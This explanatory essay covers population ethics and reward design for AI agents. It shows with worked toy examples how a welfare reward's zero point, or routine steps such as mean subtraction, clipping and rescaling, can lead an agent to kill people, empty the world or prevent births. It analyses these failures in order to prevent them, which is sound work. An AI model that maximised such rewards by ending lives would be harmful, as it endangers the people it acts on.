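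### The case for counting only suffering

Karl Popper proposed replacing the aim of the greatest happiness with the "least amount of avoidable suffering for all". Knutsson's reason for ignoring happiness is that he thinks there isn't any positive wellbeing. When he examines his own experiences, he finds relief and excitement but nothing he would call better than neutral, even after a major accomplishment. When he calls an afternoon at a spa pleasant, he means that it contains less discomfort than usual.

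Ajantaival calls theories of this kind "minimalist" views, on which a life can go better only by containing less of what is bad. He questions the assumption that enough good moments can always make up for bad ones. On that assumption, a life with long periods of unbearable agony is better than a completely untroubled life if it also contains enough pleasure. He also thinks people may mistake relief from hunger or boredom for something positive.

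That explanation is plausible for a meal after a long walk, but less so for an unexpected joke, which can delight someone who wasn't missing anything. Many people say they have experiences above neutral. Knutsson answers that the disagreement is partly about what to call an experience, and he is unsure what more anyone can say. The case for his view therefore rests largely on introspection, and people's introspective reports conflict.

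Minimalists also disagree about what is bad. In Lukas Gloor's theory, tranquilism, the bad thing is a craving to change one's present experience, so dreamless sleep is as good as any experience can be. In Christoph Fehige's theory, it is a frustrated preference, whether or not the person knows it is frustrated. Others count lost autonomy or a premature death as bad in itself. The choice of theory affects whether a painless death can harm somebody, and therefore whether an agent has any reason to avoid causing one.

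### The four residents when only suffering counts

Suppose the reward counts only shortfalls below 5. Cure raises the resident at 2 to 5, and Empty ends all four lives.

| Option | Shortfalls below 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | One resident, by 3 | −3 |
| Add | One resident, by 3 | −3 |
| Improve | One resident, by 1 | −1 |
| Cure | None | 0 |
| End | None | 0 |
| Empty | None | 0 |

The reward is never positive, and it is 0 whenever nobody is below 5, so a full cure, one death and four deaths all receive the highest possible score. An empty world always receives that score, whatever the residents were like. A designer could accidentally give an agent this reward by clipping positive rewards to zero.

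A small delay or risk breaks the tie in favour of death. If the cure takes one time step to work, the resident spends that step at 2 and the return falls by 3, while killing the resident at once does not lower it. If any survivor has even a slight chance of falling below 5 later, Empty is strictly better than Cure.

The zero point still matters. If the reward counts only shortfalls below 2, all six options score 0 and the agent has no reason to help anyone.

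### The world-destruction argument

The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this objection in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a short reply to Popper. It has the following steps:

1. If only suffering counts, the right act is whichever one leaves the least suffering.
2. A ruler controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly.
3. If humanity continues, some people will certainly suffer.
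4. Using the weapon therefore leaves the least suffering, so it is the right act.
5. But using the weapon would be wrong.
6. So it is false that only suffering counts.

Ingemar Hedenius had published a version of the argument in Swedish three years earlier, as an objection to his own theory that some evils are so bad that no good can make up for them. In a later chapter, also titled *Negative utilitarianism*, J. J. C. Smart argued that a charitable reader shouldn't attribute to Popper the view that Smart's brother had attacked.

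Step 3 requires very little suffering. Knutsson describes a version in which the world has become a paradise and the only suffering ahead is mild and brief, and the theory still implies that everyone should die. A finite weight doesn't have this implication. If λ = 3 and good and bad moments are equally intense, an empty world scores higher only if more than a quarter of the future's moments are bad.

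Knutsson's main reply is that the total view has similar implications. It treats whole populations, as well as individuals, as replaceable. If somebody could kill everyone on Earth and replace them with slightly happier beings, the total view would require it, even if Earth were already a paradise. A utilitarian who rejects the suffering-only view because of the ruler's weapon therefore has to explain why this replacement is less serious.

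One answer is that the total view requires killing everyone in fewer situations. Knutsson replies that it is unclear how to count these situations. In some cases, only the total view requires the killing, for example when the replacements would far outnumber those killed and have more happiness but also more suffering.

Knutsson also argues that killing to prevent something bad is easier to defend than killing to create something good. Vets put down injured animals, and police officers shoot people who are about to commit murder. But in those cases the one killed is suffering or a threat, and most of the ruler's victims would be neither. His comparison gives total utilitarians a reason to stop using Smart's argument against their rivals, but it doesn't make either implication acceptable.

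If an agent can end lives but not start them, a reward that sums everyone's welfare favours killing everyone only when the total welfare in their remaining lives would be negative. A reward that counts only suffering favours it whenever anyone might suffer in future. If the agent can also create digital minds, both rewards can favour killing everyone, though for different reasons.

### Do the replies help with a literal agent?

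Some defenders of negative utilitarianism argue that killing everyone would not minimise suffering. Knutsson lists several reasons why it might not. Most people want to live, so someone who cares about suffering can achieve more by compromising with them. If only humans died, more wild animals might suffer in their place, with nobody left to help them. Sentient life could also evolve again, and if humanity survived, it might reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe.

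These are reasons to doubt step 4, but they affect an agent only if they change its return. In the four-resident example, there are no wild animals and nobody to compromise with, so Empty still scores 0. A more capable agent might model such effects, but it would have no need to cooperate if nobody could resist it.

Another reply is that people produce better results by following firm rules against killing than by calculating each time. Knutsson rejects this reply as a defence of either utilitarian theory, because the killing would still be right if it had the best results. He adds that a president or dictator might do best by being willing to make an exception when the stakes were high enough. The same holds for an agent that learns a rule against killing only because the rule usually raises its return.

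A side constraint, by contrast, limits what the agent may do however much suffering is at stake. Ajantaival (2024) notes that people who hold minimalist views of value can also accept duties not to kill, or an ethics based on virtue or care. Socrethics, a self-published website, proposes human rights as a limit on any attempt to reduce suffering. If the designer removes End from the four options in the running example, the agent chooses Improve, even if it follows its reward literally.

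But the constraint covers only the acts the designer names. If the resident at 2 catches a fatal infection, letting them die scores 0, while treating them and leaving them at 4 scores −1. If the reward measures only cravings, as tranquilism suggests, permanent sedation also scores 0. An agent that controlled fertility policy could prevent all births, because each new life would probably contain some suffering. The population would then die out without the agent killing anyone.

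The designer could instead change what counts as bad. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) bases negative utilitarianism on needs rather than pleasure and pain, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. Ajantaival points out that a premature death can be bad on some minimalist views, for instance because it ruins a person's plans. If each killing subtracts d points, a full cure is better than death for any positive d. But if the agent can only raise the resident's welfare from 2 to 4, it loses 1 point for each further step of that resident's life, and killing scores higher if more than d steps remain. The penalty doesn't encourage births, because someone who never exists can't die early.

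## How reward normalization sets the zero without a decision

In the rewards compared so far, the designer picked the zero point on purpose. Programmers also shift, rescale and clip rewards for technical reasons, such as keeping training stable. These steps, known as reward normalization, are harmless in many tasks. But when the rewards are people's welfare and the agent affects how many people live, an ordinary line of preprocessing code can set z without anyone noticing that there was a choice.

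### Comparisons leave the zero open

Some rewards come from a model that has no meaningful zero to begin with. People find it easier to say which of two options is better than to score each one consistently, so developers often collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. A reward model is a program that gives each option a score r. The usual fitting method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that somebody prefers A to B is

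P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 points more than B, we should expect people to prefer A about 88 per cent of the time, whether the scores are 1 and −1 or 101 and 99. Only the difference matters, as in Thurstone's formula for the language models' wellbeing scores, so the position of zero depends on arbitrary details such as a network's random starting weights.

*Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) used comparisons to teach language models about utility. One part of its ETHICS dataset has about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios. Workers wrote each pair and ranked the two scenarios by how pleasant they would be for a typical person from the United States. Other workers ranked them again, and the researchers threw out pairs with substantial disagreement. The models learned to give each scenario a number and were tested on how often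 those numbers put a pair in the right order.

In one pair, learning on your birthday that you have cancer ranks above learning it on your wedding day. A model can rank the pair correctly with scores of −6 and −7, or with 7 and 6. Hendrycks and colleagues note that utilities are defined only up to a positive multiplier and an added constant, and neither affects their test. But if a designer added up such a model's scores over a population, a person with newly diagnosed cancer might count as a gain of 7.

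### When a shift is harmless and when it isn't

OpenAI deliberately shifted the reward scores when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and that OpenAI trained a reward model on every pair of ranked responses. The fit is "invariant to shifts in reward", meaning that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it, so OpenAI added a constant that gave the contractors' own demonstrations a mean score of 0.

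This zero doesn't change which responses are best. In InstructGPT's training, the model receives a prompt, writes one response, gets one score from the reward model and stops. Adding 10 to every score adds 10 to the return of every policy. The zero would matter if the model collected a score for each turn of a conversation and could influence how long the conversation lasted. A model that wrote slightly worse than the contractors would lose reward with every turn and gain by driving the user away.

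*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why the constant matters when tasks vary in length. The paper considers reward models that learn by comparing two short stretches of behaviour with the same number of steps. Adding 1 to the reward for each step raises both totals equally, so the model fits the comparisons just as well. But the agent that later uses this reward may be able to affect how long its task lasts, and then the constant can determine whether finishing is worthwhile, as it did for the robot in the maze.

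That point follows from algebra. Knox and colleagues tested a related prediction in small simulated grids with computer-generated preferences. They compared an agent that maximised the sum of the learned scores with one that took the highest-scoring action at each step, a choice that adding a constant to every score can't change. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, they had correctly predicted the better agent from whether walking in a circle earned a positive or a negative total.

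One remedy is to include comparisons that continue past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for every later step. In tests on 30 grids, this moved the learned scores closer to their correct values, but Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the task often remains.

In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) chose the zero explicitly. They trained agents to fly simulated jets, using comparisons between flights, and set either the worst or the best flight's score to 0 so that all rewards had the same sign. For landing, they gave the best flight 0 and every other flight a negative score, because ending an episode usually means landing successfully, and the agent should do that without delay. The choice makes no difference in the other two tasks, which always last 20 steps, so the researchers used positive scores there because they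 were easier to read.

The designers could choose the zero well because they knew whether ending an episode was good. Setting the lowest welfare score to 0 means that no life in the data counts as a loss, while setting the highest to 0 means that none counts as a gain. A designer needs a view about population to choose between these, and knowledge of a task such as landing a plane doesn't provide one.

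People's comparisons can supply the missing zero, but only when the populations differ in size, because z cancels out when the sizes are equal. In the four-resident example, Keep scores 24 − 4z and End scores 22 − 3z, a difference of 2 − z. If one point of welfare equals one unit in the Bradley–Terry formula and 73 per cent of people prefer Keep to End, the difference is 1, so z is 1.

But people have reasons to reject End that have nothing to do with the resident's welfare, such as thinking that killing is wrong. If 95 per cent prefer Keep, the formula gives a z of about −0.9, below the bottom of the welfare scale. An agent with that reward would protect the resident at welfare 2, but it would also gain by creating people with miserable lives at welfare 0, because the objection to killing lowered z.

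### Subtracting from the total or from each person

Much of the published work on training language models in 2025 and 2026 uses a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or one of its variants. As *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes it, the model writes a group of responses to the same question and each response gets a reward R. For mathematics, this is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then uses the advantage

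A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

and makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Since raising every R by 10 also raises the group's mean by 10, the advantages stay the same. A constant that the reward model adds to every response has no effect.

It would be easy to conclude that GRPO also removes the problem of the zero point, but it doesn't. Suppose a model writes four responses that recommend Keep, Add, Improve and End, and the reward for each is the sum of w − z over the residents. Leaving out the standard deviation, the advantages are:

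| Zero point | Keep | Add | Improve | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = 0 | −1.25 | 3.75 | 0.75 | −3.25 |
| z = 5 | −1.25 | −1.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 |

Training pushes the model most strongly towards Add in the top row and towards End in the bottom row. Subtracting the group's mean lowers all four totals by the same number. The term −nz, where n is the number of people alive after the action, differs between the totals, so the subtraction doesn't cancel it.

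A baseline is a number subtracted from the total. It can't change which action is best if it is the same for every action the agent could take, so it can depend on how many people are alive before the action but not on how many are alive afterwards. If the action affects how many people are alive, subtracting a fixed number from each person's welfare doesn't meet this condition, because the total amount subtracted depends on the action.

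The same line of code, x − mean(x), can perform both operations. It subtracts a baseline when x lists the rewards of several responses, but it sets the welfare zero point z when x lists the welfare of several people and the programmer reuses the mean to score actions.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a group of eight that splits seven to one. Its standard deviation is 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an even split, so dividing by it makes the advantages larger. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) also describes DAPO, a variant that removes groups whose scores are all the same. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the estimated advantages in the remaining groups are biased, and that dividing by the standard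 deviation doesn't correct this. These biases affect how much a model learns from each question, but they don't add or remove a fixed amount for each person alive.

### What common steps do to the four residents

Programmers have many ways to bring numbers into a convenient range. The table applies some of them to each resident's welfare before adding up.

| Step | Keep | Add | Improve | End | Agent picks |
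|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale 0–10 to run from 0 to 1 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 | Add |
| Rescale so the current lowest is 0 and the highest is 1 | 2.67 | 3.17 | 3 | 2.67 | Add |
| Rescale 0–10 to run from −1 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | End |
| Subtract the midpoint, 5, and clip negatives to 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | Any |
| Subtract 5 and clip to between −1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | End |
| Subtract the current highest, 8 | −8 | −11 | −6 | −2 | End |
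| Subtract the current mean, 6 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 4 | End |

Reward ranges of 0 to 1 and −1 to 1 look equally reasonable, and a programmer might choose between them based on what a software library expects. But the agent adds a resident under the first range and kills one under the second. Rescaling to between −1 and 1 puts the zero point z at 5, the midpoint of the old scale.

Min–max scaling subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range. Taking the lowest value from data adds another risk, because z then depends on who is in the data. In the second row, the lowest value is 2, so z is 2 and the agent is indifferent between Keep and End. If the data had included somebody at 0, the agent would have preferred Keep. If the survey had missed everyone in hospital, and the worst-off person in the data had therefore been at 5, z would have been 5.

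Clipping discards information as well as setting a zero. If negative values are clipped to 0, the resident at welfare 2 adds nothing to the reward, even if the agent raises them to 4. The agent therefore has no reason to help them or to avoid killing them, and it could create any number of people in agony without lowering its reward. Clipping to between −1 and 1 is worse for that resident. They count as −1 at both 2 and 4, so helping them earns nothing, but killing them removes the −1 and raises the reward by 1.

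The result also depends on whether the programmer clips before or after adding. Suppose the programmer sets z at 7, adds up everyone's scores and clips only the total at 0. Keep, Add and Improve would have scored −4, −6 and −2, so clipping raises them all to 0, and End wins with 1. If the programmer instead clips each person's score before adding, all four options score 2.

The arithmetic is certain, but it doesn't show that anyone has trained an agent this way. InstructGPT writes text, Knox and colleagues tested agents on grids, and Bewley and colleagues trained theirs to fly simulated jets. None of these systems adds up the welfare of people whose lives depend on its actions. They are evidence that routine steps introduce constants into rewards, but not that such a constant has already led a deployed agent to decide who lives.

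### Subtracting the mean

Subtracting the mean is perhaps the most natural step, since it centres the numbers on zero. If the programmer computes the mean once and keeps it fixed, the agent's choices resemble those of an agent that maximises average welfare.

Suppose n people are alive with a mean welfare of m, and the reward subtracts m from everyone's welfare. An option that leaves n′ people alive with a mean of m′ has a total welfare of n′m′, so it scores

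Σ(w′ − m) = n′m′ − n′m = n′(m′ − m)

The Keep option scores 0 because it leaves the mean at m. For any other option that leaves somebody alive, n′ is positive, so the score has the same sign as m′ − m. Such an option therefore beats Keep exactly when it raises the mean.

In the four-resident example, m is 6. End and Improve raise the average and score 4 and 2, respectively. Add lowers the average and scores −1. A designer who wrote the reward as a sum because they accept the total view would have built an agent that counts adding a newcomer with welfare 5 as a loss and the death of a resident with welfare 2 as a gain.

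The agreement with the average view holds only for comparisons with Keep. Suppose the agent could instead bring in four newcomers at 8. The eight people would then have a mean of 7, and the option would score 8 × (7 − 6) = 8. That is higher than End's score, although End has the higher average. The reward is still a sum with z = 6, so adding people above that level increases it.

If the program updates the stored mean before each decision, the zero rises after the agent kills the resident at 2. The agent then gains by killing the resident at 6 too, just as an averaging agent does. With z fixed at 6, that second death would not change the score.

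Something different happens if the program recomputes the mean after each action, from the people who are then alive. The score of every option becomes

Σ(w′ − m′) = n′m′ − n′m′ = 0

Curing the resident, killing them and torturing all four residents now earn the same reward. Dividing by the standard deviation afterwards doesn't help, because zero divided by any positive number is still zero. (An empty world has no mean, so its score depends on what the program returns for it.)

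Recomputing the mean every time is the least dangerous of these mistakes, because an agent whose reward is always 0 learns nothing and its developers would soon investigate. A fixed mean produces clear differences between options and a reward that goes up during training, so the training run wouldn't look broken.

A mean can also come from people whom the agent never meets. Suppose a programmer who only wants numbers that are easy to work with centres a welfare model on its training data, much as OpenAI centred its scores on the contractors' demonstrations. If the data come from a prosperous country with a mean of 7, then z is 7. In a poorer place where most people are at 5 or 6, the agent counts them as losses even though they may be glad to be alive.

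### Dividing by a count that varies

The same confusion between sums and averages has caused problems in training language models, where the average is taken over tokens, the word fragments a model writes one at a time. GRPO divides each response's contribution to training by its number of tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token receives a push of −0.01 when the answer has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 when it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and favours short correct answers over long ones.

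*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this partly explains why responses kept getting longer during training, which many people had taken as a sign of better reasoning. It proposes a version called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") that drops the division by length and by the standard deviation but still subtracts the mean. In tests with a small open model, wrong answers became much shorter. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated with newer methods, lists seven other methods that don't divide by length.

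The Dr. GRPO paper examined five open-source implementations of PPO, an older method, and found that all of them also divided by length, although PPO's formula doesn't. The paper suggests that the habit may have come from pretraining, where the chunks of text all have the same length, so dividing by it changes nothing important. The division stayed in the code when models began training on responses of different lengths, and it started to affect what they learned.

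Dividing total welfare by the number of people is likewise harmless only while that number is fixed. When it varies, adding bad lives can raise the average by diluting even worse ones, much as extra tokens dilute a penalty. This is only an analogy, because the bias in GRPO concerns how strongly training adjusts a model, and the length of the model's answers is not evidence of what an agent would do with people's lives.

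### The constant in economists' utility functions

A similar problem arises in economics. Economists often measure how consumption affects welfare with a formula such as −1/c, where c is the amount a person consumes. The value rises with c, and an extra unit raises it more for a poor person than for a rich one, so the formula ranks policies sensibly when the population is fixed. But the value is negative at every level of consumption. A person with 1 unit contributes −1, and a person with 1,000 units contributes −0.001, so removing anyone raises the total, however much that person consumes. If N people share 1,000 units equally, the total is −N²/1000, which is highest when N is 0.

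Adding a constant a changes this. Utility is then a − 1/c, which is zero when c is 1/a, and total utility is highest when everyone has 2/a. The best population is 500 people with 2 units each if a = 1, and 250 people with 4 units each if a = 0.5. An economist who studies taxes in a fixed population gets the same answer with either constant, or with none.

Logarithmic utility, ln c, is zero when a person consumes 1 unit, so its zero depends on the unit of account. A person who consumes $500 a year has a utility of 6.2 if the data are in dollars and −0.7 if they are in thousands of dollars. An agent that maximises total utility would create this person in the first case and prevent their birth in the second. Inflation also moves the zero. If prices and incomes double and nobody adjusts the data, each person's utility rises by 0.69 although everyone lives as before.

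In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the constant affects how much risk of human extinction is worth taking. Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone, and he asks how long society should run it. Social welfare is the total of everybody's utility, which for each person is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1 − θ)

or ū + ln c when θ is 1. The number θ (theta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and ū is a constant. With θ = 2, the formula is ū − 1/c.

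Jones sets the utility of being dead at 0 and calls this a "free normalization", since he could have chosen any other number. But once death is set at 0, the constant ū can no longer be chosen freely. Without it, utility at θ = 2 would be negative for everyone, and the chance of killing everybody would count as a benefit of the AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets extinction at 0 implicitly, by multiplying utility at each moment by the probability that humanity has survived until then.

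Jones bases ū on what Americans pay to reduce their risk of dying. These payments imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000. If today's consumption counts as 1 unit, a year of life at θ = 2 is worth ū − 1 years of consumption, so ū has to be 7. The table gives, for three values of θ, his constants, the level of consumption at which each formula reaches zero, and the total extinction risk that is acceptable under his model.

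| θ | ū | Consumption at which utility is 0 | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | About $100 a year | 33% |
| 2 | 7 | About $5,700 a year | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5 | About $11,100 a year | 2% |

All three formulas give the same value for an average American's year of life, but their zeros differ by a factor of more than 100. Much of the world's population lives on less than $11,100 a year, and an agent that applied the last formula worldwide would count most of those lives as losses. Jones doesn't propose this use, and his calibration isn't direct evidence about people that poor, because it extrapolates from what an average American will pay.

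The constant also changes his main result. If a year of life were worth three years of consumption instead of six, ū at θ = 2 would be 4. Society would then run the AI for about ten years instead of four and a half, and accept an extinction risk of almost 10 per cent instead of 4 per cent.

Researchers using the same formula choose very different constants. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also uses the logarithm, with death at 0, but sets a healthy year today at 2 points, based on the assumptions of the funder Open Philanthropy. That puts the zero at about 13.5 per cent of today's income. In Jones's logarithmic version, where a year today is worth 6 points, the zero is at 0.25 per cent of today's consumption.

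A figure based on what people pay to avoid dying measures the value of continuing a life. But Jones's second model also includes births, and there the same ū sets the value of each new life. In his simple example without discounting, a fixed number of people are born each year, and AI could double their lifespans from 100 years to 200. The population would eventually double, so a utilitarian would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction for this gain. This conclusion requires u(c) to be positive. If it were negative, doubling lifespans would double the loss, and extinction would be the best outcome.

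Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, mostly avoids using ū for new lives. His baseline calculation gives future generations a weight of 0 and values an existing American's remaining life at $10 million, about 180 times a year's consumption. The formula for the best level of spending, which comes to 15.8 per cent of national income a year, uses that value directly, so he doesn't need to know the level of consumption at which utility reaches zero. A designer whose agent affects births can't use this method, because nobody can ask people who don't exist yet what they would pay to live.

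## Choosing when the zero point and the theory are both in doubt

A designer who tries to settle the question by principle, instead of by surveys or prices, may find that no ranking of populations satisfies every condition that seems sensible. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, proved this for one plausible list of conditions and all rankings that depend only on people's welfare. Any such ranking that satisfies three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions.

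Eckersley, who applied the theorem to AI in 2019, restates it as a choice among six bad results. A ranking is complete if, for any two populations, it either places one above the other or counts them as equally good. Every complete ranking implies at least one of the six. Two are familiar: the Repugnant Conclusion, and a severe form of the Sadistic Conclusion in which the few people added are horribly tortured. The other four are:

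- **Very Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion:** for any equally happy population, there is a better one of the same size with more inequality, a lower total and a lower average.
- **Anti-Dominance:** a population can be better than another of the same size in which everyone is happier.
- **Anti-Addition:** adding a group can make things worse even though adding a larger and worse-off group would make them better.
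- **Extreme Priority:** no number of excellent new lives can make up for one person's fall from just above zero to just below it.

The total view accepts the Repugnant Conclusion and avoids the other five. Greaves points out that accepting that conclusion and its close variants avoids all the known theorems, because each assumes that some version of it is false. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of the six into an AI system while people disagree so much about which to accept.

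We can't avoid the paradox by raising doubts about measurement either. One of the earlier conditions referred to average welfare, so it assumed that we can compare the sizes of people's gains and losses. One theorist suggested rejecting that assumption to avoid the paradox. Arrhenius responded in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* with a theorem that needs much weaker assumptions about measurement.

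### A proof with four populations

Eckersley also presents a shorter theorem of Arrhenius's with four conditions:

- **Quality:** there is an equal population with very high welfare that is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- **Dominance Addition:** making everyone better off and adding people with positive welfare doesn't make a population worse.
- **Inequality Aversion:** for any group at a high level, there is a larger group at a low level such that moving everyone in both groups to a given level in between is at least as good.
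- **Egalitarian Dominance:** if two populations have the same size, one of them is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.

Four populations, close to the ones in Huemer's argument, show the conflict.

| Population | Who lives in it |
|---|---|
| Few | 1 million people at 100 |
| Mixed | The same million at 101, plus 99 million at 1 |
| Level | 100 million people at 2 |
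| Raised | 100 million people at 3 |

Suppose Few is the population whose existence Quality guarantees, and levels 1 to 3 count as very low. By Dominance Addition, Mixed is at least as good as Few. By Inequality Aversion, Level is at least as good as Mixed. (If 99 million isn't a large enough group for that condition, a larger number works without changing the rest of the argument.) By Egalitarian Dominance, Raised is better than Level. So Raised is better than Few. This contradicts Quality, which requires Few to be at least as good as Raised.

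Each theory breaks one of the conditions. The total view breaks Quality. The average view and a critical-level view with a critical level of 5 both break Dominance Addition. A view that counts only suffering breaks Egalitarian Dominance, because nobody in Level or Raised is below zero, so the two tie.

Dominance Addition is probably the condition people are most willing to drop, but dropping it isn't enough to escape all the impossibility theorems. Greaves notes that several of the other theorems replace it with a condition against the Sadistic Conclusion. *Reconstructing Arrhenius* tabulates the conditions behind six of the theorems, and only Egalitarian Dominance appears in all six.

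### Learning the ranking from people

Eckersley argues that training a reward model on people's judgements instead of writing a formula doesn't help if the model still produces a complete ranking. The theorem applies to any complete ranking, wherever it came from, and the people who supervise the training have the same conflicting intuitions.

Suppose 75 per cent of people agree with each of the four comparisons in the proof, so most prefer Mixed to Few, Level to Mixed, Raised to Level and Few to Raised. A Bradley–Terry model gives each population a single score, and because these preferences form a cycle, no set of scores can match all four. If the data contain the same number of responses for each comparison, the best fit gives all four populations the same score. The model then predicts a 50–50 split on every comparison, although 75 per cent of people chose the same side.

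If the data contain ten times as many answers about Few and Mixed as about each other pair, the fitted model predicts that 72 per cent of people prefer Mixed, which is nearly right. But on each of the other three comparisons, it predicts that only 42 per cent prefer the option the majority actually chose, so it reverses the majority's view on all three. The choice of how often to ask each question therefore determines which intuitions the agent will violate.

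Eckersley also considers combining total and average welfare with fixed weights. Weights that seem sensible for today's population can fail if technology allows a much larger one, because the total grows with the number of people while the average doesn't.

### Rankings with gaps

Eckersley proposes that we stop requiring high-stakes systems to rank all outcomes completely. A partial ranking can leave two outcomes unranked, as neutral ranges do. When a person can't say which of two outcomes is better, current training methods usually treat the answer as missing information or a near tie. Eckersley thinks people are sometimes torn between aims that can't be traded off, and that the reward should represent this.

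He proves that a ranking must leave at least two of the comparisons in such a circle open. Suppose it settles three of them as the conditions require, so that Mixed is at least as good as Few, Level is at least as good as Mixed, and Raised is better than Level. Then Raised is better than Few, so the fourth comparison is also settled, in a way that violates Quality.

Under Broome's idea of a neutral range, two gaps in the ranking can be enough. If the critical level could be anything from 0 to 5, Mixed and Raised both score higher than Few at 0 and lower at 5, so their comparisons with Few stay open. Level and Mixed tie at every critical level, and Raised is always better than Level.

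An agent can also assign probabilities to complete rankings, such as 60 per cent to the total view and 40 per cent to the average view. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one of them is 25 per cent or more. Eckersley proves more generally that in a circle of n conditions, at least one has a probability of violation of 1/n or more.

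Eckersley suggests that an agent that can't rank its options could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good or, if it is very capable, do research to break the tie. He concedes that none of these is ideal.

He also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would be less inclined to disempower people than agents certain of theirs. He offers no proof, and whether the conjecture holds depends on how the agent handles its uncertainty.

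### The four residents with z between 0 and 5

In the four-resident example, suppose the designer is confident only that z is somewhere between 0 and 5.

| Comparison | Difference in score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Improve minus Keep | 2 | Improve is higher at every z |
| Add minus Keep | 5 − z | Add is higher, except for a tie at z = 5 |
| End minus Keep | z − 2 | Keep is higher below 2, End above 2 |
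| Improve minus End | 4 − z | Improve is higher below 4, End above 4 |
| Add minus Improve | 3 − z | Add is higher below 3, Improve above 3 |

Improve beats Keep at every z, so Keep is ruled out. The range of z doesn't rank Add, Improve and End against each other. If the agent may choose any option that no other option beats at every z, it is allowed to choose End, which kills the resident at 2.

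If a designer has the agent plan for the worst value of z, the agent will choose End, which means killing. Every option's score falls as z rises, so the worst case is always z = 5, where End scores highest.

A rule that favours the status quo works better. Under it, the agent may depart from Keep only for an option that is at least as good as Keep at every z in the range. This allows Improve and Add and forbids End, but the designer still needs a way to choose between Improve and Add. The result also depends on where the range ends. If it extended to 6.05, Dupret and Plant's highest survey estimate, Add would be worse than Keep at the top of the range, and only Improve would be allowed.

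Unranked options also cause trouble across a series of decisions. Suppose the agent starts from Keep, kills the resident at 2, and later creates someone at 1. Killing the resident is unranked against Keep, and creating someone at 1 is unranked against leaving three residents. An agent that treats unranked options as permissible could take both steps and end up with residents at 8, 8, 6 and 1, which is worse than Keep at every z. To avoid this, the agent has to remember which options it gave up, and Eckersley suggests that agents whose objectives are unsettled may need to keep such records.

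### Averaging over the zero point

Most reinforcement learning agents would handle an uncertain z differently, by maximising the expected score. For an option with total welfare W and n people, that is

E[W − nz] = W − n × E[z]

so only the mean of z matters. An agent that is sure that z is 2.5 and one that considers every value from 0 to 5 equally likely make exactly the same choices.

With Dupret and Plant's mean of 2.82, Add scores 14.90, Improve 14.72, End 13.54 and Keep 12.72, so the agent adds a fifth resident. If it could choose only between Keep and End, it would kill the resident at 2, because End scores 0.82 higher than Keep.

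An agent that averages over z does not become cautious just because it is uncertain about z. Suppose the agent gives a 70 per cent probability to z = 1 and 30 per cent to z = 7. The mean is 2.8, so End beats Keep by 0.8. The agent therefore ends the resident's life, even though it thinks the life is 70 per cent likely to be worth living.

Giving suffering extra weight makes this worse. Suppose z is equally likely to be 0 or 4. The resident at 2 then contributes either 2 or −2, with an expected value of 0. If welfare below zero counts three times as much, the contribution is 2 or −6, with an expected value of −2. The agent now has a reason to end the resident's life merely because it doesn't know which value of z is correct.

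The agent can become cautious again if it expects to learn the true z. In the 70–30 case, suppose the resident has T steps left and the agent will learn z after one step. Killing the resident now is worth 0.8T more than keeping them alive throughout. Waiting one step, then killing only if z is 7, is worth 0.3 × 5 × (T − 1) = 1.5(T − 1) more than keeping them alive throughout. Waiting is therefore better than killing now if at least three steps remain. But z isn't a fact the agent can simply observe, and more surveys may not settle it, since much of the disagreement is about which question to ask.

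### Averaging over theories

The designer may also be unsure whether to add or average welfare. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) studies a natural approach, in which the designer assigns each theory a credence (the probability that it is correct) and chooses the option with the highest expected value across theories.

Weighing theories by your credence in them requires putting them on one scale. Greaves and Ord compare four people at welfare 50 with sixteen people at welfare 25. If you split your credence equally between the total and average views, the larger population has the higher expected value, because it gains 200 points of total welfare and loses only 25 points of average welfare. But if you multiply all the average view's numbers by a million, that view still ranks populations the same way, and the smaller population now has the higher expected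 value.

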